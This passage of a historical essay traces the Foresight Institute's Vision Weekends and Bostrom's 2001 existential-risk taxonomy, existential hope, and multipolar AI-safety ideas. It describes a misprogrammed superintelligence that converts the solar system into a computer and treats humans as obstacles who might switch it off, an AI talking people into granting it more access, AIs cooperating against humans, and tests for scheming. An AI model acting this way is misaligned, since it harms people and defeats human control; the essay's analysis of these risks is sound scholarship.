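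The rules for developers would carry over better, since audit trails, liability, insurance and limits on who gets the most powerful tools make as much sense for AI as for nanotechnology. They would encourage people to be careful, but they don't cover how to build an AI with good goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) referred readers to separate guidelines from the Singularity Institute for that purpose. Drexler, who was Foresight's chairman, evidently did not think Foresight's own rules had filled this gap, since he praised the work for beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

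### Bostrom's talk in April 2001

Nick Bostrom, then teaching philosophy at Yale, put nanotechnology and AI into a general theory of the worst things that could happen. His talk at the April 2001 gathering was called "Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong".

Bostrom probably presented an early version of his paper at a late-night session rather than in a main lecture. The Foresight Institute's schedule (2001) lists Drexler for two opening talks and names no one for the other main slots. The institute's separate list of evening meetings has Bostrom moderating "Dangers of the Transition" from 10 to 11 p.m. on Saturday 21 April. In the published paper, he thanks the audience at a special interest group meeting where he presented the earlier version.

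He also places it in Palo Alto, which is further evidence against the Stanford location in the Future of Humanity Institute's 2015 entry.

The paper is the best guide to what Bostrom told the members. The abstract he circulated on 12 May 2001 defines the subject much as the published version of 2002 does, but he took comments from many people in between, so some details may be later additions.

### Existential risk

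Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly (intensity). A disaster is endurable if people can recover from it or learn to live with it, and terminal if it kills them or ruins their lives for good.

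| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential disaster |

By this definition, a world war with conventional weapons would not be an existential disaster, however terrible, because humanity could eventually recover. The first atomic bomb test did count as an existential risk because some people feared it would ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom thought decisions had to rest on what people knew at the time.

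People usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential disaster after it has happened. Bostrom also argued that no country has enough reason to pay for preventing one, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and to future generations.

He divided the disasters into four classes. Three of them refer to "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than humans.

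| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Attack with nanotechnology, nuclear war, engineered virus |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | Collapse after which resources are too scarce to rebuild, world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow and undesirable form | Takeover by a single upload, permanent dictatorship |
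| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Evolution towards pure efficiency, conquest by aliens |

The evolutionary whimper is the least obvious of these. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve very fast. If some spent part of their resources on things that bring no competitive advantage, such as play, those that spent everything on growth would multiply faster and might eventually drive them out. The winners might not even be conscious. Bostrom thought the only solution might be a "singleton", a single highest authority that could, for example, tax the pure competitors. This might be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, but a singleton with the wrong values would itself be a shriek.

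In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. These correspond roughly to the old four, but he defined them by "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable, instead of posthumanity. The new classes are clearer because extinction no longer has to be sudden, and a civilisation that reaches maturity in good condition and then destroys itself overnight obviously belongs under subsequent ruination.

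### A superintelligence with the wrong goal

One of Bostrom's bangs is a badly programmed superintelligence. People tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant computer, killing the person who asked. This is essentially Minsky's worry about the Goldbach conjecture, and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively credits Minsky with the idea.

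The programmers mistakenly turn a subgoal into a final goal. They want the solution because it would be useful to people, but they give the AI no goal except finding it. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of finding the answer with an ordinary computer and a 99% chance with one the size of the solar system. If the answer is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything, the expected values are 0.90 and 0.99, so the AI builds the larger computer. This endangers people even if the AI doesn't hate them, because they are made of useful matter and might try to switch it off, and their survival has no value in the calculation.

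If the AI also valued human survival at 1,000, it would choose the ordinary computer, because the extra 0.09 would be trivial by comparison. But an AI that valued only the answer and human survival might still keep everyone alive in cages. In Bostrom's terms, that would be a shriek, and he listed flawed superintelligence under both shrieks and bangs.

Yudkowsky had called this sort of scenario an elementary design error, and Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI draft for a fuller analysis. Both men accepted that the error would be deadly. The error is easy to describe, but that doesn't show it would be easy to avoid. Programmers would have to specify everything people care about, or get the AI to learn it correctly.

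In 2001 Bostrom ranked AI as the fourth most likely cause of extinction among the bangs, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. Accidents with nanotechnology, which the Foresight Guidelines were best suited to prevent, came sixth.

### Why at least 25%

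Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and he thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He ranked the risks but did not estimate each one's probability, so readers cannot check the total by adding up the individual probabilities.

He also used several indirect arguments:

- **The silence of space.** Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, so at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of humanity, most civilisations like ours probably destroy themselves. Bostrom thought it could just as well lie in the past, for example at the origin of life. Finding life on another planet would therefore be bad news.
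- **Survivors' luck.** Humanity's survival so far does not prove that it is safe. If most planets like Earth lost their life early, the only people around to think about it would still be on the lucky ones.
- **Simulations.** Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is probably true: civilisations almost never become posthuman, posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation. This leaves fewer good futures that are still plausible.
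- **Good stories.** Films rarely end with everyone dying suddenly and without a fight, so people may find that outcome less realistic than it is. Bostrom admitted that research on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous.

None of these arguments leads to 25% in particular. By Bostrom's own account, little follows from the first on present evidence, and the second only removes a reason for confidence. The figure is a personal judgement, mostly about technologies that did not yet exist. He also gave no date by which the disaster would have to happen, so the prediction is very hard to test.

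His conclusion does not depend on the exact number, though. He wrote that even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention. With about six billion people alive in 2001, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 60 million expected deaths, excluding anyone not yet born.

### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom wanted more research and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He also proposed international agreements to share the cost of prevention, and cheap measures against particular dangers, such as tracking asteroids, stockpiling medicines and commissioning independent reviews of risky physics experiments.

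Bostrom's most controversial proposal was to keep pre-emptive force as a last resort. Suppose one laboratory has built a general nanotechnological assembler, others will soon follow, and destructive replicators are much easier to make than defences. Most countries agree to temporary controls, but one refuses. Bostrom thought the others should try persuasion first, then use force if a catastrophe was otherwise highly probable. He thought they should use no more force than necessary and might owe the country's people compensation. The danger is that governments would be judging a technology nobody had seen in action, and a mistaken or dishonest judgement could start a needless war.

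### Differential technological development

Like Merkle, Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a profitable technology. But he thought people could change the order in which technologies arrived. He called this "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

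This partly avoids the problem with relinquishment, which is that one violator can make a ban fail. A single laboratory can speed up a vaccine without anyone else's permission. Slowing down weapons still requires cooperation, but even a partial delay gives defenders more time.

Some technologies are hard to place on either side. Bostrom recommended surveillance and methods of increasing human intelligence, but conceded that dictators could use surveillance and criminals could use intelligence enhancement. He still thought both were worth having on balance, and suggested that citizens should be able to monitor the agencies that carry out the surveillance.

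Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that superintelligence could then advise them and shorten the period in which nanotechnological weapons existed without adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was if people thought it important to reach superintelligence through uploading, which nanotechnology would make much easier. Bostrom therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, even though he was describing the dangers of the transition.

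The argument works only if waiting would not make superintelligence much safer. If another ten years of research would greatly improve the chances of giving it the right goals, hurrying could do more harm than good. The absence of molecular nanotechnology has also made hurrying less valuable than Bostrom expected, as with Yudkowsky's plan.

### Maximising the chance of an okay outcome

Bostrom summed up his ethics in a rule he called "Maxipok": maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Under this rule, a policy with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster is better than one with an 85% chance, even if the second would make people richer. He meant it as a rule of thumb, since other things matter too.

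A more familiar cautious rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejected it because no action can eliminate the risk of extinction. The worst case is therefore always extinction, and under this rule the best action would be to enjoy yourself before it comes.

Maxipok also makes no distinction between a barely acceptable future and a wonderful one, which the later idea of existential hope was meant to correct. In 2015 the IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots, published an essay criticizing Bostrom's concept as "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat. This criticism is partly unfair, since Bostrom counts a permanent halt to progress as an existential disaster.

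Bostrom noticed a more serious problem with delay, which was that about 150,000 people were dying every day. If a good future has to include most of the people alive now, a safe transition eighty years later would come too late for nearly all of them and would count as a shriek. He left open whether a good future has to include them. Someone who thinks it does has a strong reason to accept more risk for speed, while someone who cares mainly about all future generations has very little reason to.

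In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected to the values behind the definition itself. They argued that research on existential risk had relied too heavily on a contested, technology-centred idea of a good future, and that the field needed more democratic ways of making its judgements. The crunch is the clearest example of the difficulty, because Bostrom's classification would call it an existential disaster if humanity lived happily for a million years without ever becoming posthuman, though many people would disagree.

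## Existential hope and AI safety at the Vision Weekends

AI had dropped off Foresight's programme by 2004 and came back at the 2017 weekend, with a focus on safety. The earliest known session on "existential hope", the chance of a change that makes the long-term future much better, was held the same weekend. Both subjects have returned regularly since, but AI safety gets far less time than biology, neuroscience or research funding.

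### AI after 2003

The Foresight Institute's programme for May 2004 has no session on AI. Most of the talks were about nanotechnology, and the main event was a debate on human enhancement between William Hurlbut, a physician on President Bush's bioethics council, and the writer Ramez Naam. The weekend of October 2005 was again off the record and for members only. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend, Participating Members Only* lists, among other talks, one on a nanotechnology prize and one by Drexler on a roadmap towards building with atomic precision.

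Foresight held no Vision Weekend in 2006. That May, the Singularity Institute and a Stanford University programme held the first Singularity Summit, a free public event. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006) lists Drexler, Peterson, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Smart and Yudkowsky among the planned speakers. Peterson's question was how to bring humanity and the biosphere safely through the singularity, which Foresight's members had discussed in Palo Alto six years before.

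The Summit probably filled a gap at Foresight rather than taking this discussion away from it, because AI had dropped out of Foresight's programme two years earlier. The discussion also already had another venue in Smart's Accelerating Change conference, held at Stanford in September 2005, which was about AI and ways of increasing human intelligence. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) announced 51 speakers and emcees, including Vinge on how to avoid a sudden and disruptive singularity. Foresight was not among the Summit's hosts or sponsors, but the Summit gave Foresight's founders a larger audience.

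The next Vision Weekend took place in November 2007 at Yahoo's headquarters in Sunnyvale. Foresight ran the afternoons as an "unconference", in which participants propose and lead the sessions, and, as an experiment, let non-members register. Foresight, then called the Foresight Nanotech Institute, suggested 14 topics in advance, one of which combined AI and "cutting-edge software". Participants held sessions on AI and uploading, according to KurzweilAI's *Foresight Unconference breaks new ground* (2007).

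AI had a much larger part in a separate Foresight conference in January 2010, on molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to the announcement carried by Boing Boing (2010), economies had grown by up to 7% a year since the Industrial Revolution, while computing capability had grown by up to 70%. An economy growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years, but at 70% it would become about 200 times as large in that time. The organisers wanted to know whether manufacturing and intellectual work could switch to the faster rate if molecular manufacturing and AGI helped to improve each other.

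It is unclear whether Foresight held any Vision Weekends between 2008 and 2016. Peterson's outside engagements roughly indicate when interest in AI picked up. Foresight listed talks by Peterson on nanotechnology and synthetic biology in October 2013, on nanotechnology in October 2014, and on AI in March 2015.

### AI safety returns in 2017

The Foresight Institute announced five panels for Saturday 2 December 2017, including "Artificial Intelligence Timelines: Safety First". The recordings it later published have different titles, including "Existential Hope" and "Intelligence: The Brain, AI, And Hybrids", so the organisers may have merged the AI panel with a planned panel on the brain. Only Sunday's strategy sessions were still off the record.

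AI had its own working group in 2018. In 2019 it had one speaker out of thirteen, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, who spoke about how to set priorities in addressing AI risk.

### Why survival might not be enough

The researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term "existential hope" in a 2015 paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the expected value of the future, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. They called the opposite, an event that makes the expected value much higher, an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story. Existential hope is the chance that such an event will happen.

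This puts risk and hope on the same scale. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and the future will be worth 10 out of a possible 100 if people avoid it. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Removing the risk would raise it to 10, but doubling the value of the surviving future would raise it to 16. If the surviving future is already worth 80, the expected value is 64, and removing the risk raises it to 80. Improving the future without reducing the risk could at most match that, since even a future worth 100 would have an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80.

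The argument for hope is therefore strong only if mere survival would leave people far short of the best they could achieve. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, removing the risk is the better choice in both cases.

Foresight's own argument is less mathematical. In February 2023 it held an event in the San Francisco area, announced in *Existential Hope Day*, with Ord, Hanson and Peterson as speakers. Foresight's complaint was that people pay a lot of attention to threats and very little to what they should aim for. "We cannot create what we cannot imagine", it said. According to its *Existential Hope Podcast*, Foresight also collects good scenarios in the hope that more people will commit to achieving one. This is a claim about motivation, and it could be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. People with an attractive future in mind may work harder for it, but they may also play down the dangers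 on the way.

### Turning hope into plans

The weekend of 1–2 December 2018 was Foresight's most systematic attempt to make plans out of existential hope. Its *Foresight Visionaries Gathering Dec 1-2 in SF* promised that there would be "no spectators". Members chose one of seven tracks, such as AI, space or health technologies, and worked on it with experts. The Foresight Institute described the procedure:

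1. Each group imagined its technology 30 years ahead, first in a dystopia and then in a utopia.
2. It wrote a third scenario, the "Existential Hope Scenario", which steered away from the first and towards the second.
3. Members looked for assumptions that would ruin the scenario if they were wrong, for points they disagreed about and for rare events that could upset everything.
4. They set goals for the next 1, 15 and 30 years and put odds on each, so that people could bet on them.
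5. On Sunday the groups presented their scenarios at the Internet Archive. Everyone else challenged them and looked for goals in different tracks that conflicted or helped each other.

Miller, Jessica Cussins and De Kai presented the AI scenarios, according to the Foresight Institute's list of recordings.

The odds are the best part of this design because they turn a hopeful scenario into a plan that can visibly fail. The one-year goals came due in December 2019, but it is unclear whether anyone checked them.

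The 2023 event produced looser results. The Foresight Institute's *Six Hopeful Visions of the Future* includes a multigenerational space habitat, "Flying Cows", a "Good Singularity" and a partnership between humans and AI called "Paretopia". The name "Paretopia" refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, for whom economists named the Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

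### Many AIs instead of one

Three of Foresight's leading figures have built a view of AI safety around this kind of mutual benefit: chief executive Allison Duettmann, Peterson, and the computer scientist Mark Miller. Duettmann's master's degree focused on AI safety, according to the Foresight Institute. In their book *Gaming the Future*, the three argue that safety should come from cooperation among many people and AIs, and that nobody should try to build one AI to run everything.

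Duettmann, Peterson and Miller regard civilisation as a kind of superintelligence already. Millions of people with different aims trade, argue and share knowledge, and so achieve things that none of them could achieve or even understand alone. A single dominant AI would have to act on one set of values, which many people would reject. Even the prospect of such an AI would be dangerous, because countries that expected to lose the race to build it would have a reason to attack first. They would rather let AIs join the existing system as new participants that would limit one another's power and deal with everyone else by consent.

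The proposal depends on secure computing, because an AI that can break into a computer can take things without consent. Desktop programs often have all the permissions of the person who starts them, so even a card game may be able to delete that person's files. Miller has long worked on "object capabilities", a design in which a program starts with no access and can use only what it is given. An AI booking a flight would get the traveller's dates and permission to spend, say, $500, but could not read the traveller's email or empty their bank account.

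This limits the damage an AI can do even if nobody knows its goals, which is an advantage over Friendly AI, which depends almost entirely on getting the goals right. It protects less well against persuasion, since a clever AI could talk people into giving it more access. They may not need much persuading, because an assistant with more access is more useful.

Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, in which AIs that devote all their resources to growth outcompete the rest, is a serious objection to relying on many competing AIs. But a world with many centres of power has a better chance of correcting a mistake than the singleton he suggested as a remedy.

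Yudkowsky's side of his debate with Hanson leads to a different objection. If one AI can improve itself far faster than the rest, it will become too powerful for the others to restrain. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all have speakers on Foresight's 2026 programme for San Francisco, compete with broadly comparable systems. But a balance among AIs would not be enough to protect humans. AIs much more capable than people might cooperate with each other and find that humans had little to offer them, which was also the weak point in Hall's plan for machine ethics.

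### The programmes from 2022 to 2026

| Edition | Dates | General ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Villecien, France, 2022 | 18–20 November | Unknown |
| San Francisco, 2022 | 2–4 December | Unknown |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 1–3 December | $700 |
| San Francisco and Berkeley, 2024 | 6–8 December | $500, doubling after 15 November |
| San Francisco, 2025 | 5–7 December | $600 |
| Puerto Rico, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
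| London, 2026 | Unknown | Sold out, price unknown |
| San Francisco, 2026 | Unknown | Sold out, price unknown |

The 2022 French edition took place in a 17th-century castle outside Paris. The Foresight Institute devoted the first day of both weekends to the current state of technology and the second to steering it towards existential hope. The dozens of talks included "Training Safe and Cooperative AI in a Game World", one on *Gaming the Future* and one on differential technological development.

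In 2023 Foresight again held weekends in two countries. The Foresight Institute's agenda for San Francisco lists six panels, none with AI in its title, although ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. The closest to the subject was "Intelligent Cooperation", with the AI researcher Peter Norvig. Existential hope had its own panel, and all of Sunday was named after it.

The theme for 2024 was "Paths to Progress". *Foresight Vision Weekend 2024* (2024) lists 29 talks, including three under "Cryptography, Security, AGI". Zac Hatfield-Dodds spoke for Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to how dangerous its models could be. Evan Miyazono spoke about supervising AI systems with specifications and simulations, and Brendan McCord about human autonomy. Only Hatfield-Dodds's and Miyazono's talks, 7% of the total, were clearly about AI safety. Participants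 added more talks on the day. The recordings in the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2024* (2024) include one on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025* gives a full timetable, which makes it the best one to count:

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| AI itself | 4 |
| AI for biology | 4 |
| AI for neuroscience | 6 |
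| AI for space and physics | 3 |
| Existential hope | 2 |
| Non-profit funding | 6 |
| For-profit funding | 5 |
| Government and policy | 3 |
| **Total** | **33** |

None of the 33 had a talk with "safety" in its title. The four speakers on AI itself were Adam Goldstein on a new paradigm, Andrew Trask on protecting privacy, Greg Wayne on universal assistants and the independent writer Gwern Branwen in a fireside chat. The titles probably understate how much the talks dealt with safety, since Goldstein's company, Softmax, works on alignment, the problem of getting AIs to share or respect human aims. The timetable also omits Anders Sandberg's "AI & Leviathan", though the Foresight Institute has published a recording of it. Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

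AI safety was easier to find in the office hours, where participants could meet organisations informally. Three of the 13 hosts on the timetable came from groups that work on risks from AI: FAR AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

Foresight held its first Vision Weekend in Britain in 2026, the institute's fortieth year. The Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom 2026* lists seven themes, including "Emerging AI Paradigms", which Apollo Research sponsored. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. *Vision Weekend United Kingdom* had announced a talk on scheming by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, but the published recording is called "The Case for AGI Safety Products". Foresight also offered a $10,000 grant for a project in frontier science.

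There is no evidence that the 2026 San Francisco edition had taken place by 5 December. At the end of November, the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2026* still listed it as upcoming and sold out, with a waiting list. The two previous American editions were both held on the weekend of the first Friday in December, so this one may have been about to start or already under way. "Secure & Sovereign AI" is the first of the event's seven themes. The speakers include Miller, Merkle and Peterson, who took part in the Palo Alto meetings more than twenty years earlier.

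### Objections to the optimistic approach

Yudkowsky once wanted AI as soon as possible, but in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He expected that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He was not writing about Foresight, but if he is right, a meeting that helps AI developers find money and colleagues could do harm even if everyone there means well. Foresight's publicity sometimes invites this criticism. *Vision Weekend Puerto Rico* lists "accelerationists" among the people Foresight hopes to bring together, under the theme "AI for X".

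Foresight's reply is that it selectively accelerates technologies with wide benefits, which is how it described its policy in 2019. That is a good answer for computer security and privacy, where progress mostly helps defenders, but a weaker one for universal AI assistants. Using AI to speed up biology also gives companies more reason to build stronger AI.

Cremer and Kemp criticise existential risk research for depending on a narrow and contested idea of a good future. Their criticism is even more relevant to existential hope, because most people can agree that extinction would be bad but disagree about what a wonderful future would look like. About 300 people attend a Vision Weekend, and in 2025 full access cost $4,000, though Foresight also sold subsidised tickets for $250. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller can reply that voluntary cooperation does not require everyone to want the same utopia,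 but a powerful technology can change the lives of people who never agreed to it.

Atkins complained in 2000 that Foresight was too attached to nanotechnology to concentrate on the singularity. Someone who considers AI the main danger could make a similar complaint about the 2025 timetable. The defence is that Foresight deliberately brings different fields together, and that researchers who want several days of AI safety can now go to specialist conferences, whereas in 2000 they had very few alternatives.

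### Grants and the AI Node

Foresight now does much of its work on AI safety outside the weekends. It gives grants for AI safety research and runs an "AI Node" in San Francisco, a shared workplace with its own computing equipment. *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node* lists security, private AI, and decentralised and cooperative AI among the subjects its members work on, along with longevity, neuroscience and nanotechnology. The safety subjects closely match the approach in *Gaming the Future*.

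None of the grants can be traced to a Vision Weekend. The clearest connection is a Friday reception in 2024 where "AI Safety Grantees" showed their projects, according to the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2024* (2024), but they already had their grants. FAR AI is more suggestive because its staff took part in 2024 and 2025, and the Foresight Institute lists one of them, Karl Berzins, among the "fellows and grantees" for San Francisco in 2026. However, that list does not separate fellows from grantees, and any grant could have come before the first visit.

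Foresight says the weekends have led to new companies, funding and partnerships, but it gives no examples in its 2026 announcements. The $10,000 prize is the only money that clearly comes from the meetings, and it is open to every field of frontier technology.
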